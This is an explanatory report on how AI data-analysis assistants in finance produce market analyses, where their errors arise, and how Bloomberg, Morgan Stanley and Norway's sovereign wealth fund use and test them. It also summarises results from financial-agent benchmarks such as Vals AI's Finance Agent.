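# AI data-analysis assistants in finance: accuracy, oversight and the risks of acting on their market analyses

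## How an assistant turns a question into a market analysis

An AI data-analysis assistant for finance is software that answers questions about markets, funds or companies in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model (or "model"), which is trained on text and produces an answer word by word. The software connects the model to data such as share prices, fund prices, company accounts and news. A user types a question and gets back a figure, a chart, a paragraph of commentary or a research note several pages long.

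Without an assistant, a person who wants such an answer has to know which database holds the numbers and how to query it, or ask a colleague who knows. Assistants are appealing mostly because they remove that obstacle. But a person who no longer asks the colleague may miss something the colleague might have known, such as that the fund changed its index two years ago. People buy and sell based on these answers, so it matters how often the answers are wrong and whether anybody catches the errors in time.

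An ordinary question such as "How did this fund do against its index over three years?" seems to ask for one number, but answering it takes several steps. A fund pools money from many investors and holds shares or bonds on their behalf. An index tracks a published list of securities and is used here to judge the fund's performance. The assistant has to settle what the user means, choose a source, fetch the data, calculate the result, perhaps draw a chart, and write some text. An error at any step carries into the later ones, often without any warning.

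### The program around the model

A model only produces text, so it can't open a database without a program called a harness to make the connection. The harness controls which tools the model has, what text it sees and what goes into the log. It matters enough that the benchmark *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for financial agents, scores the same model separately in each harness.

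When the model needs data, it writes a tool call with the name of a function and its input values, such as a fund's identifier, a start date and an end date. *FinAI Data Assistant* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. A developer first specifies the available functions and the inputs each one accepts. The model receives that list along with the user's question and returns a structured request. Ordinary software checks the inputs and runs the function, and the harness can then add the result to the model's input. An assistant that chooses and carries out several such steps by itself is an agent.

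The trace is the record of the assistant's tool calls, retrieved text and calculations. A claim is a statement that can be checked separately, such as "the fund returned 4%", and a reviewer can search the trace for support for any claim in the output. A claim with support in the trace is grounded, though it can still be false if the retrieved data were wrong.

### Which fund, which index, which three years

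Many funds come in several share classes, which hold the same assets but differ in fees, currency, or whether they pay out or reinvest income. If the assistant picks a class whose fees are half a percentage point a year lower than the user's, it will overstate the three-year return by about one and a half percentage points. "Its index" should mean the index named in the fund's documents, and a model that substitutes a more famous one may compare a small-company fund with the S&P 500. "Three years" could end yesterday, at the last month-end or at the end of the last calendar year, but the fund and index must be measured between the same two dates.

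When a question doesn't specify the reporting currency, fiscal calendar or accounting standard, a careful colleague would ask. An assistant can ask too, or it can choose a default without saying so. In *FINNEXTASSIST*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that makes these choices explicit. Before the agent retrieves anything, its planning stage fixes all three and assigns each item in the future report a source and a test of correctness.

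Assistants sometimes use data from the wrong period. For *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an agent seven times on the same 18 questions without changing anything. The agent, which the testing company Vals AI distributes, had seven tools, including web search and a calculator. The questions concerned filings, the reports that listed companies must publish (in the United States, the annual one is the 10-K and the quarterly one the 10-Q). In six of the seven runs, the agent opened an Amazon filing for the wrong fiscal period. For three other companies, it made the same mistake in some runs but not in others. On a separate set of questions, it once read a company's 10-K for fiscal 2024 even though the one for fiscal 2025 was in the same search result. The equivalent mistake with a fund would be to report a three-year return that was correct last spring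 but is now out of date.

An assistant can choose the wrong source even when the dates are right. Li and colleagues give the example of a web snippet with an incorrect revenue figure for a company whose own filing had the correct one.

### Fetching the numbers

If the data are in a database, the assistant needs a query to retrieve them. One approach is to have the model write the query from scratch in SQL, the standard language for databases. In *From Benchmarks to Production*, Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues (2026), who work at the technology company Kensho, tested how well this works on the databases behind a commercial financial data service. They used 359 questions drawn from six months of real user queries.

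The databases these assistants query use number codes for financial items and period types. To answer "Nvidia revenue from 2020 to 2025", a query has to link several tables and filter for item 28, which stands for total revenue, and period type 1, which stands for annual (2 is quarterly). The codes' meanings don't appear in the column names, and a query with the wrong code runs without an error but returns the wrong numbers.

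Sehanobish and colleagues adapted seven published general-purpose methods, all running on Claude 4.5 Opus, a model from 2025. At least 99% of the generated queries ran, but the best scores were only 46.6% on company financials and 49.6% on transactions such as takeovers. On the company questions, between 64% and 96% of each method's failures contained at least one wrong code. Retrying helped little. Generating ten candidate queries doesn't help when all ten share the wrong code, and a method that repairs queries after an error message never gets one, because a query with the wrong code still runs.

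The Kensho team's system, which looks up the codes in the reference tables before writing the query, reached 68.8% and 65.2%. A manual audit found that many of the answers marked wrong contained the correct values with a harmless column added or missing. Counting those as correct raises the figures to about 85% and 76%. The team designed both the winning system and the test, and newer models may well do better unaided. But even a newer model has to get a code from somewhere else if it doesn't appear in the text the model is given.

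Kim and colleagues don't let the model write queries. Experts prepare a small set of query templates, and the model only picks one and fills in the blanks. In their tests, this method completed every task, while letting the model write its own queries failed on some. The tasks were simple, such as finding the last ten closing prices for Nvidia, and templates can't answer questions that nobody foresaw. They also don't protect against wrong inputs, so a correct template filled in with the wrong share class will return accurate data about the wrong shares.

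### When the model answers from memory

A model can also skip retrieval and answer from what it learned in training. A retrieval error typically produces a real number from the wrong row, date or document, and a reviewer can use the trace to find where it came from. When the model answers from memory, the number may be right, nearly right, or invented but plausible, and the trace contains no source for a reviewer to check.

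In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested language models with 197,000 questions about the annual revenue of American listed companies between 1980 and 2022. They accepted any answer within 10% of the true figure. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, met that standard for 54% of companies for 2017 and 6% for 1995. The models were more likely to give a correct figure for large companies, but also more likely to give a badly wrong one, because they were less likely to give no figure at all. Current models surely contain more data than these older ones, but a model that finished training months ago cannot contain last night's unit price.

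Retrieval can improve a report a great deal, but it doesn't help every model. Li and colleagues give scores out of 100 for reports on 64 listed companies. In the section on financial performance, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 12.8 without search and 53.9 with it, while DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 14.6 to 12.7. Across whole reports, four of the eight models they compared gained less than a point from search. They think unsorted extra material can add as much noise as information.

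Assistants also mix the two modes. *FrontierFinance* (2026), another benchmark for finance agents, tracked where agents got the addresses of the web pages they tried to open. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 26.7% pointed to sites that had not come up in any earlier search, so the model had supplied them from memory. These addresses failed markedly more often than ones from search, partly because some didn't exist. Trying to open a missing page wastes time but produces an error message, whereas using a misremembered revenue figure does not.

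### Price return and total return

Suppose every step so far went well. The fund's unit price was 10.00 at the start of the three years and 9.80 at the end, and along the way the fund paid out 0.60 per unit in income. There are two standard ways to state the result:

- Price return: (9.80 − 10.00) / 10.00 = −2%
- Total return, without reinvestment: (9.80 + 0.60 − 10.00) / 10.00 = +4%

The two returns have opposite signs, although they use the same data and dates. Published total returns usually assume that the investor reinvests the income in the fund, which changes the figure again. If the unit price was 9.60 on the payment date, the 0.60 of income buys 0.0625 of a unit, and 1.0625 units at 9.80 are worth 10.41, a return of 4.1%.

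Indices also have a price version and a total-return version. If this one gained 1% in price and 7% with dividends, the comparison the user asked for has four possible results.

| Fund figure | Index figure | Fund minus index |
|---|---|---|
| Total return, +4% | Total return, +7% | −3 points |
| Price return, −2% | Price return, +1% | −3 points |
| Price return, −2% | Total return, +7% | −9 points |
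| Total return, +4% | Price return, +1% | +3 points |

The assistant should give the answer in the first row. In the last row, a fund that trailed its index appears to have beaten it, even though both inputs are accurate. This mistake is easy to make because a tool that returns index levels may well return the price version unless the call specifies the total-return version. Comparing a return in euros with an index in dollars is similarly misleading. So is an error in the formula, such as treating a 4% return over three years as 4% a year. The annual return is about 1.3%, whereas 4% a year would have compounded to 12.5%.

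Models used to have a reputation for bad arithmetic, and the usual remedy is to have separate code do the calculations. In Li and colleagues' system, the model calls functions that compute ratios, returns and currency conversions. The system scored 75.0 on calculation tasks, about 30 points above the commercial research agent they used for comparison, although better-organised data also contributed to the difference.

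A calculator gives an assistant the wrong answer if the assistant enters the wrong figures. Galeone and colleagues describe a run in which an agent with a calculator divided by the revenue of one business segment when the question called for that of the whole company. Li and colleagues show an agent that computed a price-earnings ratio (share price divided by earnings per share) without first converting the two figures to the same currency.

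Some of the errors that graders mark are too small to matter to an investor. On the question with the wrong divisor, the same agent in another run rounded 60.41 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 60. That answer was off by about 0.7%, and the graders allowed only 0.5%.

### Drawing the chart

Stock splits are a common source of error in price charts. If a company splits a share trading at 400 four for one, its holder now has four shares at 100 each, still worth 400 in total. A chart of the raw prices shows a 75% fall, even though nobody lost money. Dividing all prices before the split by four corrects this. Exchange-traded funds sometimes split their units too, so the same error can affect the fund question.

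A sudden 75% drop might make a reader suspicious, but when a company gives holders one new share for every ten they own, the raw price falls by about 9%, which a reader could mistake for a bad week of trading.

Data vendors publish series that already contain the correction, often under the name "adjusted close". Some of these series also adjust for dividends. If an assistant computes a return from one of them and then adds the 0.60 payout, it counts the dividend twice. Sehanobish and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity among their system's remaining errors, since a user who types "stock price" could mean the adjusted close, the last close or something else.

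*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested chart-making more broadly. It had models extract numbers from long documents, derive the quantities to plot, and draw the chart, and it scored each stage separately. The finance tasks used 10-K filings. The extraction score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the numbers it needs and adds fewer wrong ones.

Eight models, mostly from late 2025, scored an average of 0.385 for extracted figures and 0.249 for derived ones when they received only the relevant tables. With complete filings, on a sample of 50 tasks, the averages fell to 0.167 and 0.139. Claude 4.5 Opus produced a working chart for each of the 50 tasks, but it scored 0.17 for the charts' extracted figures and 0.12 for their derived ones.

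The scores are rough because the matching compares values and ignores labels, and Tang and colleagues suspect that some filings were too long for some models to process in full. A model also has a much easier task when its harness passes it two clean columns of fund and index prices. Still, the drop from tables to full filings suggests that charts can go wrong before they are drawn, when the model extracts the numbers. The drawing code can run without errors on mostly incorrect numbers, and the finished chart doesn't show that they are wrong.

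### Writing the explanation

In the last step, the assistant writes the text. It often adds an explanation the user didn't ask for, such as that the fund lagged because it held fewer technology shares than the index. To support that claim, the trace would need to include the fund's holdings over the three years, the index's weights and the returns of each sector. If it contains only two return figures, the explanation is unsupported, though it may be true. Fund commentary written by people nearly always gives a reason for performance, so a model trained on it tends to do the same.

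Measured performance is also weakest at interpretation. Li and colleagues' system scored 76.1 for recognising facts and 75.0 for calculation, but 20.9 for interpretation, which was the highest of the 24 systems they compared. Their design sensibly allows for this by marking an item as unsupported after two failed attempts to find support for it.

Readers can't judge an assistant's analysis by how clearly it is written, because a model writes just as clearly when its numbers are wrong. With a human analyst, they have some reason to treat clear writing as a clue, since someone who writes a muddled paragraph has often done muddled work.

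In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems and asked which were correct. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones. Adding an explanation in favour of the answer raised that to 75%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers from roughly 53% to 58%, going by the rates in the paper. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%.

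With 25 people in each group, a five-point gap is weak evidence, and the study used exam problems rather than fund reports. A more informative result is that even the best groups judged only 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The earlier experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) had a similar result on length, with longer explanations making users more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy.

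### Four uses of the same answer

Researchers usually sort financial AI by task. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025), for instance, groups 42 datasets under seven headings, including question answering, text generation and decision-making. Sorting by what happens to the output afterwards is more useful for judging risk. In the third row of the table, for example, the assistant reports that the fund trailed its index by nine points when the true gap was three.

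If the user is looking up a fact, the damage is one wrong number, which anyone can correct in a minute by checking the fund's factsheet. If an analyst is drafting research, the nine points become one claim among dozens in a note that other people will read. Human review means that a person checks the output before anyone publishes it, sends it to a client or acts on it. That person now has to find the wrong claim among the correct ones.

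An assistant may go further and recommend selling the fund and buying an index tracker. That advice depends on the investor's taxes, time horizon and other holdings, none of which appear in a table of returns, so it could be bad advice even if the nine points were right. If the assistant places the order itself, the sale may go through before anyone has read the analysis, and a later correction won't undo the tax bill or restore the old price. Whether an assistant can place orders depends more on the harness than on the model, because a model can only recommend a sale unless it has a tool that sends orders to a broker.

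## Assistants in use at Bloomberg, Morgan Stanley and Norway's sovereign wealth fund

Professional investors already use assistants like these in their daily work. Bloomberg sells one to its subscribers, Morgan Stanley built several for its own staff, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses Anthropic's model Claude to screen its portfolio. Most of the public information comes from the firms or their suppliers, and it covers what the tools can do in much more detail than how often they make mistakes.

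### Bloomberg's assistant in the Terminal

The Bloomberg Terminal is a subscription service that gives traders, analysts and fund managers live prices, news and analytical tools. In February 2026 Bloomberg released a test version of ASKB, an assistant that answers plain-language questions by searching the Terminal. According to the launch announcement, Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026), several agents work in parallel on market data, company documents, news and research from more than 800 providers. Technology Magazine (2026) puts the number of documents at 400 million. ASKB returns written answers, tables and annotated charts, and can assemble longer reports, such as a briefing before a company announces its earnings.

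ASKB's answers link to their source documents and news stories. When an answer involves data analysis, ASKB also shows the Bloomberg Query Language (BQL) query it ran, which the user can rerun in Excel. This helps with the silent query errors that Kensho's tests found, because someone who reads BQL can see whether ASKB chose the total-return index or the price version. But many people will use ASKB because they don't know BQL, and the code won't help them much.

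In an example from The Cryptonomist (2026), a user asks ASKB how fast card spending at Starbucks has grown in each of the last four weeks, compared with a year earlier, and how that trend compares with estimates of revenue growth for the second quarter of 2026. Starbucks ends its financial year around the end of September, so its second quarter runs from January to March, while the second calendar quarter runs from April to June. If the user asks in mid-April, the four weeks of spending straddle these two quarters, and the estimate could be for either. Both numbers could therefore be accurate, with correct links, but not comparable.

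Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, described how the company tests its assistant, ASKB, in A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*. ASKB combines commercial models, open-weight models (which anyone can download) and Bloomberg's own small models. It doesn't use BloombergGPT, the finance model Bloomberg unveiled in 2023. Bloomberg checks that each new model meets an internal target, but publishes neither the target nor the results. It does show Terminal users how closely its card-spending data have tracked the figures companies later reported. Buyers can therefore judge the data, but they have to run a trial or trust Bloomberg on the assistant's accuracy. Accuracy seems to matter to them. When Bloomberg polled more than 100 decision-makers from British financial firms in April 2026, half named invented facts and numerical errors as their main barrier to adopting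 AI.

Software also checks individual answers. Barlow said Bloomberg can test whether a number in a summary came from the cited source. By August, Bloomberg (2026) was advertising "built-in validators" that check each answer before the user sees it. Checking numbers against the cited source should catch most invented ones, but it is less useful when a summary misapplies a real number. For example, if a summary gives last year's profit margin as this year's and the cited document contains both, the number passes the check.

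After that, the checking is up to the user. Barlow expects "the human to be the one directing", and says that for now ASKB gathers and summarises data so that people can make decisions. But the August update encourages people to use it where they are unlikely to check much. A fund manager can read a scheduled report on the train, or ask from a phone between meetings why a share is moving. A link to a news story shows the manager that the story exists and when it came out, but not that it moved the price.

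ASKB has moved from testing to general availability, according to Bloomberg's *De volgende evolutie van ASKB* (2026), the Dutch text of an announcement from 15 October. The English text, *The Next Evolution of ASKB* (2026), adds that users can bring in their own Bloomberg chats, worksheets and files.

### Morgan Stanley's research assistants

Morgan Stanley started earlier, in September 2023, with a much smaller collection. It gave its financial advisers, who look after private clients' money, an assistant that draws on about 100,000 research reports and other documents. Fortune (2023) reported that the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. While the bank was still testing the tool, Fortune (2023) noted that Morgan Stanley's own analysts had warned that ChatGPT could "generate answers that are seemingly convincing, but are actually wrong".

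OpenAI, the supplier, describes the testing in *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*. Advisers and prompt engineers (people who write and refine a model's instructions) graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team used the grades to improve the instructions. The bank also ran a set of sample questions every day, known as regression testing, so that the team would find out within a day if a change to the search method fixed one answer but broke others. At first the system could answer 7,000 questions. The bank now says that the system can answer any question from the 100,000 documents.

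Advisers are sensible graders because they know what clients ask and can recognise an answer that is correct but useless. However, OpenAI doesn't report the grades, the number of answers graded or the pass mark, so outsiders can tell that the bank had a serious testing process but not how well the assistant did. A daily sample also covers very little of what people might ask once the assistant accepts any question.

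In October 2024 Morgan Stanley (2024) announced another assistant, AskResearchGPT, for staff in investment banking, trading and research. It searches the bank's research, which grows by more than 70,000 reports a year, and can summarize several reports together with links to each. Employees can move the result into an email draft with one click and edit it before sending it to a client. The employee who sends the email is the last person at the bank to check the text, although the client also gets the links.

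Staff were using AskResearchGPT instead of phoning or emailing the research department, according to CNBC's *AI on the trading floor*. An analyst on the phone would probably know which reports are out of date. The library takes in roughly 190 reports a day, so it is bound to contain many old ones that newer ones contradict, and a summary of an old report can still link correctly to its source. Much of the library also consists of opinions and forecasts, which may be wrong even when the summary is faithful.

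With the client's consent, the bank's meeting tool, Debrief, turns the recording of a meeting into notes and a draft follow-up message, and the adviser reviews both. The notes are easier to check than a summary of five reports the adviser hasn't read, because the adviser was at the meeting and can compare them with memory.

### Norway's sovereign wealth fund

Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which is worth about $2 trillion and invests in more than 7,200 companies. Semafor's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund turns to AI* (2025) reports that it had 676 employees in May 2025, or about one for every eleven companies, and many of them don't research companies. The fund now uses Claude to screen investments for ethical and reputational risks, according to Motilal Oswal's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to use AI for ethical investment screening* (2026). In November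 2024 it began using AI to analyse governance and sustainability information, and in 2025 it expanded to large language models.

Bloomberg's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Says AI Ends the Need for Climate Hires* (2025) quotes a plan to use AI to "extract signals from company dialogues", presumably the fund's own records of meetings with companies it part-owns. The plan also mentions using AI to improve investment decisions more broadly.

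If Claude's screen wrongly flagged 2% of the 7,200 companies, staff would have 144 extra cases to check, which is tedious but manageable. If it missed a company that uses forced labour, quite possibly nobody would look, because the screen is meant to direct people's attention. To find out how often Claude misses such companies, the fund would need people to examine a random sample of those Claude had passed.

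The fund has said less than Morgan Stanley about how it tests its tools, or about whether flags link to the evidence for them. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, has talked more about speed. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that monitoring risks at companies used to take days and now takes minutes, and that a risk department "sells down positions with high risks as an outcome". On that account, staff in the risk department have to decide whether a warning is right before they sell, so the time saved is a clear gain only if they don't spend less time checking warnings.

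The fund also publishes its holdings as a database on Snowflake, a commercial data platform. Norges Bank Investment Management's instructions, *How to access the data*, explain that the individual holdings may not add up to the official total, for instance because the fund also holds cash, and that the database leaves out changes of company name. An assistant that matched companies by name could therefore report that the fund had sold one company and bought another, when a single company had changed its name. An assistant given only the tables, without the instructions, will miss these explanations.

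Anthropic's *Snowflake powers enterprise data intelligence with Claude* reports an accuracy of more than 90% for turning complex questions into database queries. That figure comes from internal benchmarks and doesn't cover the fund's work. Accuracy on this task depends heavily on the database, and the published methods that Kensho tested scored far lower even though they also ran on a Claude model.

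### Adoption and time saved

The most striking figures are forecasts. In June 2026, *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia* (Shaw, 2026) reported an executive's view that AI may let advisers handle three times as many clients. Larridin, which tracks companies' AI projects, lists a 2024 Reuters report in which Morgan Stanley's chief executive said AI could save advisers 10 to 15 hours a week, at least a quarter of a 40-hour week. Other figures describe the present, but they are based on very different kinds of evidence.

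| Figure | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 98% of Morgan Stanley's adviser teams actively use the assistant | Company figure, published by the supplier | OpenAI |
| "Access to documents" at Morgan Stanley rose from 20% to 80% | Company figure, with no definition | OpenAI |
| Productivity at the Norwegian fund rose 15% | Average of employees' own estimates | Fortune |
| Reports in 16 languages take the fund 10 minutes instead of days | Statement by the chief executive | Semafor |

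The 98% figure is the closest to a measurement, since a bank can count who logs in. But it counts teams, so a team of eight might qualify when only two members use the tool. It also doesn't show whether the answers were good. High use suggests that advisers find the assistant convenient. They would probably have dropped a tool that embarrassed them in front of clients every week, but errors that nobody notices wouldn't put them off.

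The fund's 15% figure comes from internal surveys. If it were accurate for everyone, it would equal about 100 extra employees. People are not very good at estimating how long a task would have taken by another method, and the respondents knew that their chief executive was enthusiastic about AI. *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) gives a higher figure, 20%, but describes it as a goal the chief executive had set three years earlier.

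The claim about reports is easier to believe, because models translate and format quickly and the old process took days. But the ten minutes seems to cover only producing the reports, so the total is longer if someone who reads Japanese then checks the Japanese version. To measure the time saved properly, a firm would give the tool to some teams and not to others, and count the time spent on drafting, checking and corrections.

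### Corrections to Bloomberg's AI news summaries

Outsiders can examine the Bloomberg newsroom's error record because news organisations publish their corrections. In January 2025, Bloomberg began placing three AI-written bullet points at the top of articles. *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) quotes a New York Times report by Katie Robertson that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries by late March. The Washington Times (2025) searched independently and found at least 20 cases in which Bloomberg had removed a summary after publication.

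The errors included wrong dates and figures. In one case, Bloomberg broke the news that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day. The article was right, but the AI-written bullet points above it gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. A trader who read only the bullet points could have acted on the wrong date.

Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards and that they were meant to complement its journalism, according to *Bloomberg's AI-Generated News Summaries Had At Least 36 Errors Since January* (Best of AI, 2025). It also said that journalists had full control and could edit or remove a summary at any time, according to the podcast Jawbreaker. But in *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025), some staff said they couldn't stop the system from publishing errors. Both accounts could be true if journalists could change a summary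 only after the software had published it, in which case the fastest readers would see a mistake before it was corrected.

The 99% figure and the three dozen corrections are hard to compare without knowing how many summaries Bloomberg published. Thirty-six is 1% of 3,600 summaries, or about 50 a day over those ten weeks. If Bloomberg published many more than that, either the failure rate was well below 1% or Bloomberg left many failures uncorrected. Someone also has to notice an error before it can be corrected, so the number of corrections is only a minimum for the number of errors.

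This was an easier task than most of what ASKB does. The model only had to summarise one article, written by a journalist and presumably read by an editor, without choosing a source or calculating anything. The summaries date from early 2025, and both the models and Bloomberg's checks have surely improved since then. But checking that a date appears in the cited source would still miss this kind of mistake if the summary attached a real date from the article to the wrong event.

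### How the designs differ

Morgan Stanley's research assistant works from a closed library, which prevents some of the failures that affect agents on the open web, such as made-up web addresses and snippets with the wrong revenue figure. But the library mostly contains the bank's own views, so an employee who asks whether a share is expensive gets Morgan Stanley's opinion, perhaps without any sign that other banks disagree.

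ASKB covers hundreds of research providers, so it is more likely to find the disagreement. It also has more chances to pick a bad source, particularly now that users can add their own chats and files. An answer could then be based on a colleague's guess in a chat message, even if it links to the message correctly.

Links are still a big improvement on free text. With a link, a reader who doubts a revenue figure may be able to check it in a minute, whereas finding it again from scratch can take as long as the original work. But readers still have to click, and the news summaries contained errors that remained even with the full article on the same page. A link can point to the single source of a quotation or reported figure, but checking a calculated return requires the query and the formula, which is why ASKB's visible code matters.

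The products also differ in how their answers are used. A person reads a research summary and may notice that something looks odd, but code can run without anyone reading it. On 28 October 2026 Bloomberg (2026) introduced a coding assistant for BQuant, the part of its service where analysts write programs to analyse data. One program's output can become another's input. If the first program uses price returns where it should use total returns, every fund's figure in the final ranking may be slightly wrong, with no single number standing out.

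ASKB's saved workflows raise a similar problem. AI Magazine's *How Bloomberg is Using Agentic AI for Complex Workflows* describes plans to let them run on a schedule or when the market moves, and to let colleagues share them along with the underlying BQL formulas. Sharing has a real advantage over each person typing their own question, because one careful analyst can correct a formula for the whole team. But until someone corrects it, the whole team gets the same error each time the workflow runs, and colleagues won't detect it by comparing their figures because the figures will match.

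Morgan Stanley has gone further and has agents that carry out instructions, though so far only for administrative tasks, not market analysis. Celent (2026) describes a platform whose agents help open and maintain accounts and move money. Newsquawk's *Morgan Stanley (MS) expects the rollout and refinement of advanced "Agentic AI"* adds that an agent for clients can already look up information and will be able to make payments in the next phase. Unlike some retail products, none of these agents trades on its own analysis.

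In June 2026 Morgan Stanley also opened its workplace platforms to agents it doesn't run, which can read data on the shares that employees receive from their companies (Ramesh, 2026, *Morgan Stanley opens workplace wealth platform to AI agents*). An employee could ask such an agent whether to sell those shares. Morgan Stanley would have supplied accurate data, but its daily test questions and the advisers who grade answers cover its own assistants, so they wouldn't check the outside agent's advice.

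## A test on company filings with known answers

Bloomberg, Morgan Stanley and the Norwegian fund say little about how often their assistants are wrong. Outside testers can measure how often the underlying models are wrong by asking them questions that experts have already answered from company filings. One of the largest such tests is the second version of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026). Its final results, dated 29 October, cover 81 models.

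Experts reviewed all 927 questions, which Vals AI aims at the level of a second- or third-year analyst in an investment bank. The company publishes 27, licenses 450 and keeps 450 private. Scores come only from the private questions, so developers can't train their models on those answers, though they could train them on the licensed questions, which cover the same categories.

Every model uses the same harness, which has six tools: a search of the US regulator's filings database, a web search, a page downloader, a search within downloaded pages, a calculator and a share-price history. Each model has two hours per question, and a late answer scores zero. Vals AI runs each model three times and reports the average.

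### How an answer gets its score

Each question has a list of checks with different weights. Some checks are "dealbreakers", which cover facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain. The main score, partial credit, is the weighted share of checks an answer passes, but it drops to zero if the answer fails a dealbreaker. The stricter all-pass score is 100 if the answer passes every check and 0 otherwise.

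One sample question asks for the difference between Home Depot and Lowe's in days of inventory, a measure of how long goods wait before they sell. Suppose the difference is a dealbreaker with a weight of 5, each company's own figure has a weight of 2, and a comment on the cause has a weight of 1. An answer that lacks only the comment scores 90 for partial credit and 0 for all-pass. An answer that gets only the subtraction wrong scores 0 on both measures, even though the checks it passed carry half the total weight. This is harsher than most exams, but reasonable for investment work, where correct inputs are of little use if the conclusion is wrong.

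Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best partial-credit score in October, 65.40%. The best all-pass score was 55.79%. If both scores belong to the same model, 44% of its answers failed at least one check, and those answers averaged only about 22% credit. Most of them must have received little or no credit, so the usual problem was probably a wrong central fact rather than a missing detail.

### Strong on earnings, weak on valuation

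The best score depends heavily on the kind of question.

| Category | Sample task | Best score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Compare a company's quarter with its earlier guidance | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | Compare three retailers' spending priorities | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Compare two retailers' days of inventory | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Measure how a share reacted to an announced sale | 79.7% |
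| Disclosure analysis | Track Boeing's segment reporting over three years | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | Reconcile Honeywell's operating income with its segment profit | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Rank large banks by capital above the required minimum | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Rank recent takeovers by price relative to earnings | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Judge whether Ralph Lauren could justify buying Capri | 34.5% |

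Different models lead in different categories, so no single model reaches all nine figures.

The hardest categories have also improved fastest. In June 2026 the best overall score was 57.86%, and the best all-pass score was below 46%. Models already scored above 70% on earnings analysis and the general questions, but no more than 23% on financial modelling and precedents. Gemini 3.5 Flash set the June record at a cost of $2.51 per question, and by October GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.85% for about 10 cents per question.

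Scores are harder to compare between versions of the test. OpenAI's o3 led the first version, from 2025, with 48.3%, according to The Decoder. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) with 64.37%, but it scored 51.51% on version 2, which has harder questions and stricter limits on rounding.

Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2. As of 25 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on version 2.1, 69.5%, among the 15 models that Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) breaks down by test. Much of the four-point gain over October's best score, which was on version 2, probably comes from the change of test. Seven of the 15 models have scores on both versions, and all seven did better on version 2.1, by between 2 and 10 points. Gemini 4 Argon, October's best model, rose to 67.7%, about two points behind Fable.

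### Did Centene owe its customers a rebate?

One of Vals AI's published questions is about Centene, an American health insurer. US law requires health insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. If they spend less, they have to refund the difference. The share they spend is called the medical loss ratio. The question is whether Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in fiscal year 2025 or 2020, what the ratios were and, if it owed no rebate, in which year it came closer to owing one.

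For the company as a whole, the ratios are simple to calculate:

- 2025: $157,702 million of medical costs / $171,556 million of premiums = 91.9%
- 2020: $86,264 million / $100,055 million = 86.2%

Both ratios are above 85%, which suggests that Centene owed no rebate and came closer to owing one in 2020. The model's answer, which Vals AI published, begins with "No" for the company as a whole, gives both ratios and identifies 2020 as the closer year. It scored 100.

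But "No" is a doubtful answer. The law applies the minimum separately to each state, legal entity and type of plan, so a company can exceed 85% overall and still owe refunds on some of its plans, as Centene did. The answer that scored 100 includes a note in brackets that Centene had set aside $294 million for such refunds at the end of 2025 and $238 million at the end of 2020. Companies record a liability only for refunds they expect to pay, so a literal reader could fairly answer "yes, in both years".

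There is also a case for "No". Analysts usually look at the ratio for the whole company, and Vals AI says its questions rely on such conventions. The words "if not" also suggest that the question's author expected that answer. The choice of 2020 is slightly easier to defend. The refunds owed were larger in dollars in 2025, but larger as a share of all premiums in 2020, at 0.24% against 0.17%.

Vals AI's standard is that each question should have one correct answer "with no room for competing interpretations", but this question doesn't meet it. An investor who asked about rebates because they reduce revenue might stop reading at "No", but would want to know about the $294 million.

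Outsiders can't check how many of the private questions have the same flaw. Even if one in twenty did, and a model got them all wrong, it would lose only five points. The best model on version 2 fell almost 35 points short of a perfect score, so most of its lost points must have other causes.

### Correct formulas with wrong numbers

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (July 2026) gives more detail on how financial models go wrong. An agent receives a business scenario and source files, and must build a complete Excel workbook that would take a human expert at least five hours. In one task, the agent plays an associate at a private-equity firm and turns a software company's raw customer data into linked sheets on sales, lost customers and retention.

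Each task has two modes. In one, the agent fills in a template, and its cells must match an expert's exactly. In the other, it starts from an empty workbook and is graded separately on numbers, formulas and presentation.

In October, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, 76.67%. When it started from an empty workbook, it scored 89 for formulas and 81 for presentation, but only 64 for numbers. GPT-6 Astra scored 87 for presentation but only 60 for numbers.

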